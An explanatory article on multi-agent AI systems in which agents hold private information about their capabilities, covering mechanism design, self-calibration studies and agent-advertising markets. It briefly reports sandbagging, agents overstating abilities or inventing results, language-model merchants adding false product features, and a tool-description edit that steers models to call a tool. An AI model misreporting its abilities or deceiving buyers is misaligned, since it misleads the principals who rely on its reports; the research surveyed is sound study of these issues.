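# Multi-agent AI systems with private information about their own capabilities

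## What it means for an AI system to have private information about its abilities

A multi-agent AI system is a group of AI agents that divide work, trade, or check each other's output. Today these agents are mostly programs built around large language models. An agent has private information about its abilities when it has information about what it can do that the other agents and the people in charge lack. Economists have studied private information among firms, workers and bidders since the 1960s, and AI researchers have begun to apply the economists' tools to AI agents that hand tasks to other agents.

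A planning agent running a software project has a subtask to assign, repairing a fault in the payment code, and two agents from different suppliers, A and B, are available. Both, one or neither may be good at such repairs, and the planner cannot tell which before the work comes back. It can ask them, but if both say they can do the job, it knows no more than before.

The planner here is the *principal*, the person or system that assigns tasks, permissions or rewards. A's *capability* is what it can do and what it can find out. *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* (Bergemann, Koh and Morris, 2026) calls these execution capability and information capability. Execution capability is the set of actions open to an agent (can A write a working patch and install it?), and information capability is the quality of the signals it gets (can A locate the fault from the error logs?). An agent's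 *type* is everything it privately knows that bears on its choices, including its capability, preferences and beliefs.

A *report* is any behaviour that others treat as a statement of type. Examples include saying "I can fix this", a bid, a stated probability of success and a test score. Bergemann and colleagues also count an agent's conduct during a trial period. A *mechanism* is a rule, fixed in advance by the principal, that turns reports and results into assignments, permissions and payments. A simple but poor mechanism is to ask both agents whether they can do the task and toss a coin if both say yes.

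### Strong and weak agents as a game

What A should claim depends on what A expects of B, on what A thinks B expects of A, and so on without end. Harsanyi's (1967) *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* avoids this regress with a method that is still standard. The game begins with a lottery that assigns each player a type. Everyone knows the odds, but each player sees only its own type. This turns an unknown game into a known game with some hidden moves, so ordinary game theory applies. Game theorists now call this a Bayesian game.

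Capability fits easily into the scheme. Harsanyi observed that one can treat an action a player cannot take as one with a payoff so bad that the player would never choose it. One can treat differences in information the same way, because a player who knows more has more strategies available, since it can make its moves depend on more.

In a hypothetical example of such a game, two agents are each equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent repairs the fault 90% of the time and a weak one 30%. The planner asks both agents whether they are strong or weak, gives the job to the one that says "strong", and tosses a coin if their answers match.

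If agents earn one point for getting the job and nothing otherwise, saying "strong" can only raise an agent's chances, whatever its type, so both always say it. Economists call it pooling when all types send the same report. The planner then has to choose by coin flip and gets a working repair 60% of the time. If it knew the types, it would get one 75% of the time, since at least one agent is strong in three cases out of four.

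A claim that anyone can make freely and nobody can check is called *cheap talk*. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard example of a used-car seller. A seller with a sound car would gladly reveal its condition, but the buyer cannot rely on the seller's word, so the car may go unsold. Similarly, a strong agent in the planner's queue may be passed over because the planner cannot rely on what the agent says about its own ability.

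Cheap talk can still carry information if the stakes are right. Suppose instead that both agents earn a point whenever the repair works, whoever did it, and that the one that did the work earns 0.2 extra. Their interests now largely coincide. If A is weak and B reports honestly, A can expect these payoffs:

| Weak A says | B is strong | B is weak | Average, B strong half the time | Average, B strong one time in five |
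|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weak" | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| "strong" | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.54 |

At even odds, a weak agent gets 0.65 by admitting it is weak and 0.60 by claiming to be strong, while a strong agent gets 1.05 by saying "strong" and 0.80 by saying "weak". Honest reporting by both is therefore a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which each type of each agent does the best it can, given its beliefs about the others. The planner can now tell strong agents from weak ones without checking their reports, and it gets its 75%.

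The last column shows how fragile this is. If strong agents are rarer, at one in five, a weak A gains by overstating its ability. A's ability and pay are the same as before, and a false claim is worth more only because A now believes B is less likely to be strong.

### What honest mechanisms can achieve

A mechanism is *incentive compatible* when no agent gains by a false report if the others are honest. The shared-reward scheme meets this condition at even odds but not at one in five. According to *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' survey for that year's economics prize, Leonid Hurwicz's original 1972 definition required honesty to be each agent's best choice whatever the others did. At even odds, the shared-reward scheme still fails this stricter test because a weak A gains by overstating its ability whenever B says "weak".

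The *revelation principle* narrows the search for a good mechanism among all the interviews, contests and bidding rounds a principal could devise. If a mechanism achieves some outcome in equilibrium, then a mechanism in which each agent simply reports its type, and honesty is optimal, can achieve the same outcome.

The proof starts with any mechanism and an equilibrium of it in which an agent of type *t* sends the message *m(t)*. In a new mechanism, each agent reports its type, and the principal treats a report of *t* as the message *m(t)* under the old rules. If an agent of type *t* could gain by reporting another type *t′*, it could also have gained by sending *m(t′)* in the original mechanism, so the original behaviour would not have been an equilibrium.

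For the scheme in which agents earn a point just for getting the job, the honest version asks A and B for their types, enters "strong" for both whatever they answer, and tosses the coin. Neither agent has any reason to lie, because its answer changes nothing. So the principle does not guarantee that the principal will learn anything useful. It does imply that if no mechanism with honest answers reaches a given level of performance, no other mechanism reaches it in equilibrium either. Sometimes this limit is low. Hurwicz proved that in a standard exchange economy, no mechanism that passes his test and leaves everyone at least as well off as staying out can guarantee a fully efficient result.

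The principle assumes that the principal sticks to its rule after reading the answers. It also concerns only one equilibrium at a time, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences warns that participants may end up in another, worse equilibrium of the same mechanism. Bergemann and colleagues do not solve this problem in their own framework, but suggest that solving it could help deter agents from colluding at the principal's expense.

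### Hidden type and hidden effort

So far the planner has lacked information only about the agents' types, but it may also be unable to see what they do. For example, A might get the job and skip the full set of tests, even though it could run them on its patch. Economists call problems caused by hidden types *adverse selection*, and these types exist before anyone assigns the work. They call problems caused by hidden effort or other hidden actions after the assignment *moral hazard*.

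*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates moral hazard with a worker in a gold mine. The mine yields either $2,000 or $500 of gold, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. The employer can see how much gold is found but not how hard the worker tries. On a fixed wage, the worker shirks and the employer's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find is enough to make hard work worthwhile for the worker, and it raises the employer's expected profit to about $1,433.

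A bonus like this gets a capable but idle agent to work. It cannot make a weak agent more capable, though combined with a penalty for failure it might discourage a weak agent from volunteering. The planner may not be able to tell from results alone whether an agent is idle or weak, because a strong agent that makes little effort and repairs 30% of the faults leaves the same record as a weak agent that repairs 30% at full effort.

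The line between hidden types and hidden actions is harder to draw for AI agents than in textbook economics. Economists draw it at the signing of a contract. Rauba and colleagues concede that this has no clear counterpart here, and propose deployment as the nearest equivalent. Tests before deployment blur the line further, because an agent that deliberately fails a test, behavior that AI researchers call sandbagging, takes a hidden action to give a false report of its type.

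### What it means for a trained system to gain

The arithmetic above relies on the assumption that agents act to get more points. These points are money for a miner, but their meaning is less clear for a language model. Bergemann and colleagues offer two interpretations.

On the literal reading, an AI system's preferences are its rewards. Developers first train a model to predict text, then reinforce some kinds of output over others. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that these rewards are complex and change between stages of training, so it is often unclear what the finished system pursues. On the other reading, "preference" is shorthand for coherent behaviour. If a system's choices are stable and consistent enough, an observer can describe them as if the system were maximising some quantity, without claiming anything about what goes on inside it.

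The shorthand reading seems safer for most purposes. It turns "A has an incentive to overstate" into a testable prediction that A will overstate more often under rules that reward overstating. But if a system's choices are not coherent, the shorthand doesn't describe anything real, and equilibrium calculations about that system are of little use. Rauba and colleagues respond that utility maximisation is a more natural assumption for language-model agents than for people, because developers explicitly train these agents to optimise objectives. However, training a model to optimise a score does not establish that the model will choose its words to raise any score when it acts as agent A.

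In practice, much of what A pursues comes from its instructions. Bergemann and colleagues note that an AI system's preferences are usually conditional on what it has been told to do. An agent told by its supplier to win contracts may act as if it had an incentive to overstate its abilities, even if the underlying model has no stable aims of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue similarly in *Intelligent AI Delegation* that, although models have underperformed strategically in controlled experiments, most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda against their users. They expect this to change once agents act for different people and firms whose objectives the other side does not know.

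### Mistakes and misreports

When A says that it can repair the fault and then fails, it may have misjudged its ability rather than lied. Tomašev and colleagues describe current models as prone to overconfidence even when they have their facts wrong. Harsanyi's model excludes this error because each player always knows its own type. A theorist can adapt the model by having A's type include A's estimate of its success rate instead of the true rate. An honest report then gives the planner that estimate, including any error in it.

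Penalties can deter an agent from deliberately misreporting its abilities. But an agent that cannot tell a hard fault from an easy one will keep making the same errors whatever the penalty, or will stop volunteering, so the planner would do better to measure its success rate directly.

In a middle case, a false report benefits the agent although nothing in the system represents a plan to deceive. Bergemann and colleagues describe how selection could produce this. Developers retrain or remove systems whose misconduct they detect, so the misconduct they miss survives into later versions. Selection might also favour agents that overstate their abilities, if operators keep whichever version wins the most work. One way to look for honest error is to vary what the agent gains from a report, because honest errors should stay roughly the same while strategic ones should change with the gain.

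### Whether anything is really private

A sceptic could object that little of this information is private. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 prominent agents, nearly all of which run on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A planner's owner can try those models on sample tasks at leisure. A model is also a file, so its developer can copy it, rerun it and inspect its internals, which an employer can't do with a job applicant. Hammond and colleagues cite an argument that agents written in machine-readable code might disclose private information more easily than people can, with help from cryptography and from interpretability tools, which are used to work out what happens inside a model.

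Whether A repairs the fault depends on its tools, its context (the text it has in front of it as it works) and the operator who wrote its instructions, as well as on the model. Rauba and colleagues point out that each sub-agent reads material that never reaches the supervisor unless the sub-agent passes it on. Access to the model's parameters would not let the supervisor determine whether A can repair the fault, because the computations that large models carry out are hard to reconstruct from their parameters. The supervisor could read every intermediate step of every sub-agent, but then it would have little reason to delegate.

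Suppliers also publish little that would fill the gap. Staufer and colleagues, who relied on public documents and correspondence with developers and ran no tests, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the thirty agents they studied came with safety evaluations of the agent itself rather than its underlying model. These figures concern safety more than skill, so they are indirect evidence, but they show that a product can be poorly documented even when its underlying model is well known.

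Timing adds to the difficulty. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) stresses that a principal typically commits to an AI system before it knows which problems will come up, and that a more capable system will face different problems from those the principal would have faced alone. A good record on past problems is therefore only a partial guide to how the system will perform on new ones.

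All this shows that success is hard to predict, but the reply depends on A having private information, and uncertainty that A and the planner share doesn't count. When a planner calls three copies of one model, using prompts it wrote and tools it supplied, the planner and the copies may be equally informed about the chances of success, which would leave the copies nothing to misreport. The reply is strongest when A belongs to another firm that knows A's tools, instructions and record on similar jobs and doesn't disclose them. In that case, A and its operator together are the informed party.

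Information that A picks up during the work is harder to classify. A may open a log file and find signs that the fault is deeper than the planner supposed. The contents are private because the planner has not seen the file. But they count as private information about A's own ability only if A can use them to estimate its chances of success better than an outsider could.

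## How well AI systems know what they can do

Harsanyi's model assumes that every player knows its own type. For agent A, this would mean knowing, before it starts, how likely it is to repair the fault. Researchers test this assumption by asking a language model how likely it is to succeed at a task and then having it attempt the task. On programming tasks, the models' estimates are far higher than their actual success rates, and are often only a little better than chance at separating the tasks they will solve from those they will fail.

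Early results on simpler tasks were more encouraging. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues asked models whether their own answers were true. According to *Not One Belief* (2026), large models' judgements were fairly well calibrated on many single-turn tasks. Most work that people give to agents, however, takes many steps.

### Calibration and discrimination

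Suppose A estimates its chances on five faults, tries to repair them all, and succeeds on two.

| | Result | A's estimate | 40% every time | A's estimate minus 30 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault 1 | repaired | 90% | 40% | 60% |
| Fault 2 | failed | 80% | 40% | 50% |
| Fault 3 | repaired | 70% | 40% | 40% |
| Fault 4 | failed | 60% | 40% | 30% |
| Fault 5 | failed | 50% | 40% | 20% |
| Average | 40% repaired | 70% | 40% | 40% |
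| Brier score | | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| AUROC | | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.83 |

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. If an agent's estimates average 70% but it succeeds 40% of the time, it is overconfident by 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error is a finer measure, calculated by sorting the estimates into bands and averaging the gaps between each band's average estimate and its success rate.

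*Discrimination* is the ability to give higher probabilities to tasks that will succeed than to those that will fail. Researchers usually measure it with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success had a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. A's two successes and three failures make six pairs, and the success has the higher estimate in five of them, so A's AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83.

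The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. It is the average squared difference between estimate and result, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. Lower scores are better. A's score is (0.1² + 0.8² + 0.3² + 0.6² + 0.5²) / 5 = 0.27.

An agent that estimates 40% every time gets a better Brier score than A, even though its estimates don't distinguish one fault from another. But a planner that knows A's usual bias can do better than both by subtracting 30 points from each of A's estimates. The subtraction leaves the AUROC unchanged because it keeps the estimates in the same order. A planner can therefore correct a steady bias without changing the agent, but it cannot improve poor discrimination this way. Discrimination also matters more to the theory, because it shows how much A knows about particular tasks beyond its average record.

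### Estimates before the work

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments with Llama, GPT and Claude models. In the first, they asked each model to estimate its probability of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark in a single attempt, and warned that a failure would be a very serious mistake. The models then tried the tasks in separate runs.

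Barkan and colleagues found that every model they tested overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they would complete from tasks they would fail (AUROC above 0.5). More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at making this distinction than weaker ones. Claude models improved with capability, but most of them were still worse at it than several Llama and GPT models. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning because a model could otherwise have solved the task before predicting the result, so the experiment doesn't show how well these models predict when they can reason first.

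In the second experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine contracts, one at a time. Each contract paid $1 for correct code and cost $1 for incorrect code. The model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it learned the result before seeing the next contract. The contracts came from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed. There were 512 trials, one for each possible sequence of nine solvable and unsolvable tasks. A model that accepted everything or nothing could expect to break even, and one with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents per contract on average.

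Some models learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour and roughly broke even. For most models the AUROC improved only slightly, so the extra profit came mainly from turning down work. If a model's estimates are at all informative, the contracts it turns down first are disproportionately ones it would fail. On the ninth contract, every model's average estimate was still above 50%.

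Barkan and colleagues also checked whether the models' decisions made sense given their own estimates. An agent that cares only about expected profit should accept whenever its estimate is above 50%, and one that dislikes risk should demand more. For each level of accumulated profit *w*, they looked for the cut-off *p* that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones, and it predicted nearly all decisions. At the cut-off, a rational agent is indifferent between accepting and declining, so

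*p* · *u*(*w* + 1) + (1 − *p*) · *u*(*w* − 1) = *u*(*w*),

where *u* is the value the agent acts as if it places on money. Solving this for one level of profit after another gave a *u* that rose with profit for every model, as rational choice requires, and showed aversion to risk. On this evidence the models chose sensibly but started from the wrong probabilities. For example, a model that puts its chances at 70% when they are really 45% will accept a contract that loses ten cents on average.

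This gives some support for treating models as if they maximise something, but less than it seems to. Each model gave its estimate and then its decision in the same short reply, so the decision may have followed from the number it had just written. The prompt also included an instruction to decline contracts the models weren't confident about, which could explain their caution. And a model that accepts nearly every contract will fit a low cut-off whatever its estimates are.

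### Estimates during and after the work

In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested ten models on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software faults that take many steps to fix. Each model could make up to 70 tool calls per task and gave a new estimate of its chance of success after each call. The researchers expected the estimates to improve as the models became familiar with the task, but all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became substantially less overconfident. For just four models, final estimates were significantly better than first estimates at distinguishing the tasks the model would solve from those it would fail. Models that used step-by-step reasoning did no better than the rest.

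In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) studied newer models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote each repair, and a second agent running on the same model estimated the repair's chance of success. The second agent gave its estimate either before the attempt, with read-only access to the code, or afterwards, with the finished patch to review. In another version, it was told to look for bugs in the patch before giving an estimate.

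| Model | Actual success | Predicted after the attempt | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models discriminated slightly worse after seeing the finished patch than before the attempt, though none of the differences is statistically significant. With only 100 tasks, the 95% intervals are wide. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the interval runs from 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and from 0.46 to 0.70 after. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch draws the reviewer's attention away from the difficulty of the task. In one case, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the repair depended on the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a plausible patch,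 it estimated 82%, but the patch failed.

Looking for bugs reduced overconfidence from 39 points to 26 for GPT-5.2-Codex, from 55 to 40 for Gemini and from 34 to 20 for Claude. GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates fell by 11 or 12 points on both successful and failed patches, so the search did not help it tell them apart. A simple statistical correction of its original estimates gave much better calibration. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on failed patches and 8 on successful ones, and Gemini's by 18 and 5. This would mean that both models got better at telling failed patches from successful ones, but neither difference was statistically significant.

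Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude's average estimate of its chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, and it fell slightly more on attempts that later succeeded.

A planner could have ignored these estimates and made better predictions by using each model's average success rate. Stating 35% for every task would give GPT-5.2-Codex a Brier score of 0.23, while its actual scores in the three conditions ranged from 0.31 to 0.40. Using Claude's average success rate would give a score of 0.20, while its actual scores ranged from 0.26 to 0.36. The planner would need a record of each model's results on similar tasks, but with that record it could predict an agent's success more accurately than the agent can.

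### Smaller and newer models

Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary (2026), in *Blind Spots*, compared two models small enough to run on a consumer device, Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B, with GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights. Each model estimated its chance of completing command-line jobs from their descriptions alone, and the researchers compared these estimates with the model's results over repeated attempts. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 was overconfident by 13 percentage points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The gaps were two or three points wider on the harder benchmark.

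On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both estimated an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. A planner would have received the same report from a strong agent and a weak one, as in a pooling equilibrium, although nothing in the prompt rewarded a high estimate. Qwen3.5-9B's estimate was more accurate on another task, where it estimated an 18% chance and succeeded in 1 of 32 attempts.

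GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark was 0.21, against 0.30 to 0.40 for the small models. But predicting its average success rate of 73% every time would have given about the same score, 0.20. The comparison also includes only one large model, so it is hard to say how much of the difference comes from size.

Progress is clearer when models judge their own answers to questions. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 had a Brier score of 0.251 (lower is better), and the later Claude Opus 4.6 had 0.103, about the same as the one human tester. Opus 4.6 answered 76% of the questions correctly and would have scored 0.18 if it had stated 76% confidence in every answer, so its estimates helped identify its wrong answers.

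Mid-2026 models still show large gaps between confidence and accuracy when they have to search for the answer. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave models 41 finance and insurance questions, three times each, with the relevant documents mixed in among many others. GPT-5.6 Sol stated a confidence of at least 90% for 118 of its 123 answers. Its confidence in those 118 answers averaged 98%, but 81% of them were right. The gap was smaller for Anthropic's Fable 5. When it stated a confidence of at least 90%, its confidence averaged 93.5% and 89% of its answers were right. The automatic grader rejected some correct answers because of their wording, so the true gaps may be smaller.

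A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its correct answers from its wrong ones. *TCSAlgBench* (2026) covers 398 proof problems in theoretical computer science. On these, Claude Opus 4.8 had a calibration error of about 2%, compared with 17% to 19% for GPT-5.5, but an external checker accepted only about 2% of Opus 4.8's proofs. When so few proofs are accepted, a model can get a low error by rating every proof as unlikely to be correct. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often and had calibration errors between 4% and 12%, which did not fall steadily as it used more reasoning.

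Agents also misjudge how long their runs take. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1, and found that they mostly overestimated their running time in advance. Their estimates after a run relied heavily on time cues in the transcript. Without these cues, the typical error grew fivefold for Sol, 2.5-fold for Astra and 1.9-fold for Fable 5.1. An outsider who read the same transcript could presumably have made similar estimates.

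Even when an agent judges a task correctly, it may not report what it has found. In *Agentic Self-Awareness*, Chen, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) gave a GPT-5.5 agent 64 impossible or contradictory command-line tasks, such as recovering eleven records when only five had ever existed. The agent identified the obstacle in 54 of them, but it declined for the right reason and without inventing a result in only 26 of those. This tests whether an agent can recognise that a task is impossible for anyone, not whether it can recognise that a task is beyond its own ability.

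Training may help agents predict their own failures. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes a small agent that researchers rewarded, in text-based environments, for confidence that matched its results. The agent got better at telling early on which tasks it would fail, without succeeding less often. It did not clearly get better at telling good attempts at the same task from bad ones. With enough past results, a planner could learn much the same about which tasks the agent is likely to fail.

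### Whether another model can predict better

*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) had models predict whether their own answers and those of other models were correct. Models showed no consistent advantage over other models in predicting their own results, which they should have had if they had inside knowledge of their own abilities.

A stronger model can also judge finished work better. Suvarna and colleagues asked each model to pick the best of 32 attempts that Qwen3.5-9B had made at each task. Picking at random would succeed 42% of the time, and picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would succeed 85% of the time. Qwen3.5-9B reached 54% when judging its own attempts, while GLM-5.2 reached 65%.

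There is some evidence that models have inside knowledge of how they will behave, which is different from knowing whether they will succeed. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), a model's explanation of its own answer was more useful for predicting what it would do in a changed situation than another model's explanation of the same answer, across all five model families. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives weaker support. After training, a stronger Qwen model could predict a Llama model's behaviour better than the Llama model itself could, although a different pair of models did show an advantage for self-prediction on one task.

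Most of these tests give a model and its observers the same task description. They don't cover cases where A's supplier has given it tools, instructions and past results that the planner hasn't seen. A might then predict its own performance better than the planner can, if it uses this information. But in Barkan and colleagues' contracts, some models barely changed their estimates after being shown their own failures.

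### Shared errors

A planner might try to correct one agent's estimate by asking another. In Kaddour and colleagues' study, three models predicted before each attempt whether the repair would succeed, with estimates above 50% counted as predictions of success. All three agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of these agreements were correct. When the models looked for bugs, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. Timing may explain part of the change, since the models made these estimates after the attempt.

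General optimism could produce most of the false agreement. Models that nearly always predict success will nearly always agree, and when they succeed only 22% to 35% of the time, they will usually be wrong together. The figures therefore don't show that the models overlook the same flaws.

Other studies find more specific overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when two models are both wrong, they often choose the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models do this more often. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found signs that GPT-4.1 and Claude models share confident errors on difficult science questions, but the sample was small and the result exploratory. Sánchez compared models from six companies and found an average correlation of 0.43 in which questions they got right. The correlation fell to 0.21 under a provisional regrading, so the size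 of the effect is uncertain. If shared errors are common, B's agreement with A is weaker evidence than an independent second opinion.

### What noisy self-knowledge does to the theory

In the earlier example, each of the planner's two agents is equally likely to be strong (90% success) or weak (30%). If each agent now has only a signal of its own strength that is right 70% of the time, an agent with a "strong" signal succeeds 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% = 72% of the time, and an agent with a "weak" signal succeeds 48% of the time.

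If both agents honestly report their signals, the planner gets a working repair 66% of the time, compared with 60% from a coin toss and 75% with full knowledge of the types. Honest reports therefore achieve less than half the possible gain. *MarketBench* (2026), which studies agents that bid for software tasks, also identifies weak self-assessment as a limit on how well work is allocated.

Noise also weakens the incentive to be honest. Under the shared-reward scheme, with its extra 0.2 for the agent that does the work, an agent that knew it was weak did better by admitting it. With signals that are right 70% of the time, an agent with a "weak" signal gets these payoffs if B reports honestly:

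| A has a "weak" signal and says | B says "strong" | B says "weak" | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "weak" | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| "strong" | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 |

A now gains by overstating its ability. A may be strong after all, and B may be weak despite what it says, so the repair suffers less on average when A takes the job, and the extra 0.2 outweighs that loss. In this example, honest reporting is an equilibrium only if the signals are right at least five times in six.

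A signal that is right 70% of the time predicts success with an AUROC of about 0.63 in this example, close to the best values that Kaddour and colleagues measured before models attempted a task. A signal that is right five times in six has an AUROC of about 0.71. The exact thresholds depend on the example's payoffs and success rates, but a reward scheme that makes honesty the best strategy for agents that know their abilities can fail to do so for agents that know them only as well as those models did.

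## When an AI system gains by overstating its abilities

In the examples so far, one planner set the rules and chose between two agents. In an open network, suppliers publish agents that strangers can hire, often through agents of their own. A supplier paid for each job gains whenever buyers overestimate its agent.

### What agents advertise

Two open standards describe how agents find and call one another's services. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, lets agents delegate tasks to each other. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects models to tools such as databases. An agent that uses A2A publishes an *agent card*, which the Agentic AI Foundation describes as a structured account of what the agent can do and how to reach it.

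A card names the agent and its version, gives an address for sending it work, and lists its skills. Each skill has a name, a description and keywords, and may include sample requests. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a developers' reference for version 1 of the standard, describes skills as things the agent is "likely to succeed at", but the card has no field for a success rate. Agent A's card could list "repairs payment code" whether A repairs 90% of faults or 30%. Suppliers could add a success rate through an extension, but buyers would still be relying on the supplier's own claim.

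The card has a field for a digital signature, but an exaggerated card can still carry a valid one. Ghumare explains in *A2A v1.0* (2026) that a valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since it was signed, and that the buyer must decide separately whether to trust the organisation that signed it.

MCP tool descriptions contain even less. In the July 2026 version of the specification, a tool definition has a name, a description and an input format, but no field for a success rate or a signature (Model Context Protocol, *Tools*, 2026). It can also include annotations, which *Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Hungerford, Morrow and Chang, 2026) explains as statements about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data or can also destroy it. The specification requires client programs to treat these annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

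An unreported success rate matters more when agents pass work along a chain. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) calculates that if three agents in a row are each right 85% of the time and fail independently, the final result is right about 61% of the time.

### The market for lemons

If buyers cannot tell good providers from bad ones, the good ones may leave the market. The economist George Akerlof made this argument about used cars in 1970, and Mittal applies it to networks of AI agents.

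Suppose three kinds of provider are equally common and each provider can do one job. A right answer is worth 10 to a buyer and a wrong one is worth nothing.

| Provider | Right answers | Average value to buyer | Provider's cost | Gain from trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 95% | 9.50 | 8.00 | 1.50 |
| Middling | 75% | 7.50 | 6.50 | 1.00 |
| Weak | 50% | 5.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

If buyers knew which provider was which, all three could sell at a profit. But if every provider claims to be right 95% of the time, a buyer can't tell them apart and will pay at most the average value, (9.50 + 7.50 + 5.00) / 3 = 7.33. This is less than the strong provider's cost, so the strong provider leaves. The average value of the remaining two is 6.25, which is less than the middling provider's cost, so it leaves too. Only the weak provider is left, selling for at most 5.00, and the total gain from trade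 falls from 5.50 to 3.00.

The collapse depends on the costs. If the strong provider's cost were 7 instead of 8, all three would stay and sell at 7.33. The example also assumes that each provider can take only one job, but a software supplier can often run more copies. If the weak provider could take every job, losing the other two would do no harm here, because the weak provider offers the largest gain per job.

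Mittal also describes how the same result can occur without any supplier leaving. A supplier that pays for a better model or more careful testing gets the same price as one that doesn't, so it stops paying for them. This seems the more likely route for AI agents, since a supplier can switch to a cheaper model without changing the agent's card.

Mittal illustrates this route with a simulation in which providers that invest are right 92% of the time and those that don't are right 55% of the time. Half of the providers invest at the start, but within a few rounds almost none do, and reliability falls to 55%. Mittal chose these success rates, ran no language models, and describes the paper as a conceptual argument rather than a report of measurements. The result follows from the simulation's assumptions and is not evidence that real agent networks behave this way.

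### Buyers who believe the claims

Language models acting as buyers often believe claims they cannot check, whereas the lemons argument assumes that buyers discount such claims. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) tested the effect of adding one sentence to a tool's description, which said that the tool was the most effective one for the purpose and that the model should call it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B then used it more than seven times as often as an identical tool with the original description. Combining several edits to the description raised this to more than eleven times. Because the added sentence contains an instruction as well as a claim, the models may have been following the instruction rather than believing the claim.

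*Advertising to Agents* (2026) reviews other experiments of this kind, including one in which the quality of the descriptions affected which of five equivalent MCP servers a model chose.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, tested both sides of a simulated market built from real product catalogues. Language models acting as merchants wrote competing product listings. Between 63% and 80% of the features they added under pressure to win sales were false, even when they were told to be honest. In a separate test, models acting as buyers compared an honest listing with one for the same product that included invented features. They chose the dishonest one between 80% and nearly 100% of the time, depending on the model and the number of invented features.

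The market fails differently with buyers like these. If buyers in the example believed all three claims of 95%, they would pay up to 9.50 per job and no provider would leave. The average answer would be worth 7.33, so buyers would lose up to 2.17 per job on average. The weak provider would also gain more from its false claim than it does when buyers are sceptical.

None of these experiments had agents exaggerate their own success rates. The tools being compared worked equally well, and the false listings described products. Some simulations of agent marketplaces leave the problem out. For example, *Agent Exchange* (2025) assumes that every claim about capability is true.

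### When honest claims can survive

Mittal's formal model has two types of provider, strong and weak, and buyers pay more to a provider they believe is strong. Let *g* be how much more a provider earns when buyers think it is strong than when they think it is weak. A weak provider therefore gains *g* by passing itself off as strong.

If claims are free and nobody can check them, the model has only pooling equilibria, as in the planner example when agents earned a point just for getting the job. This result depends on providers being paid according to what buyers believe, so it does not cover arrangements like the planner's shared-reward scheme.

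Mittal then adds a test that a provider can pass to earn a credential. Passing costs a strong provider *c*<sub>H</sub> and a weak one *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c*, because the weak one has to fake an ability it lacks. A separating equilibrium, in which only strong providers get the credential, exists if and only if

*c*<sub>H</sub> ≤ *g* and *c*<sub>H</sub> + *c* > *g*.

The first condition makes the test worthwhile for a strong provider, and the second makes faking it unprofitable for a weak one. If the test costs a strong provider almost nothing, the only remaining condition is *c* > *g*, meaning that the cost of sustaining a false claim must exceed the gain from it.

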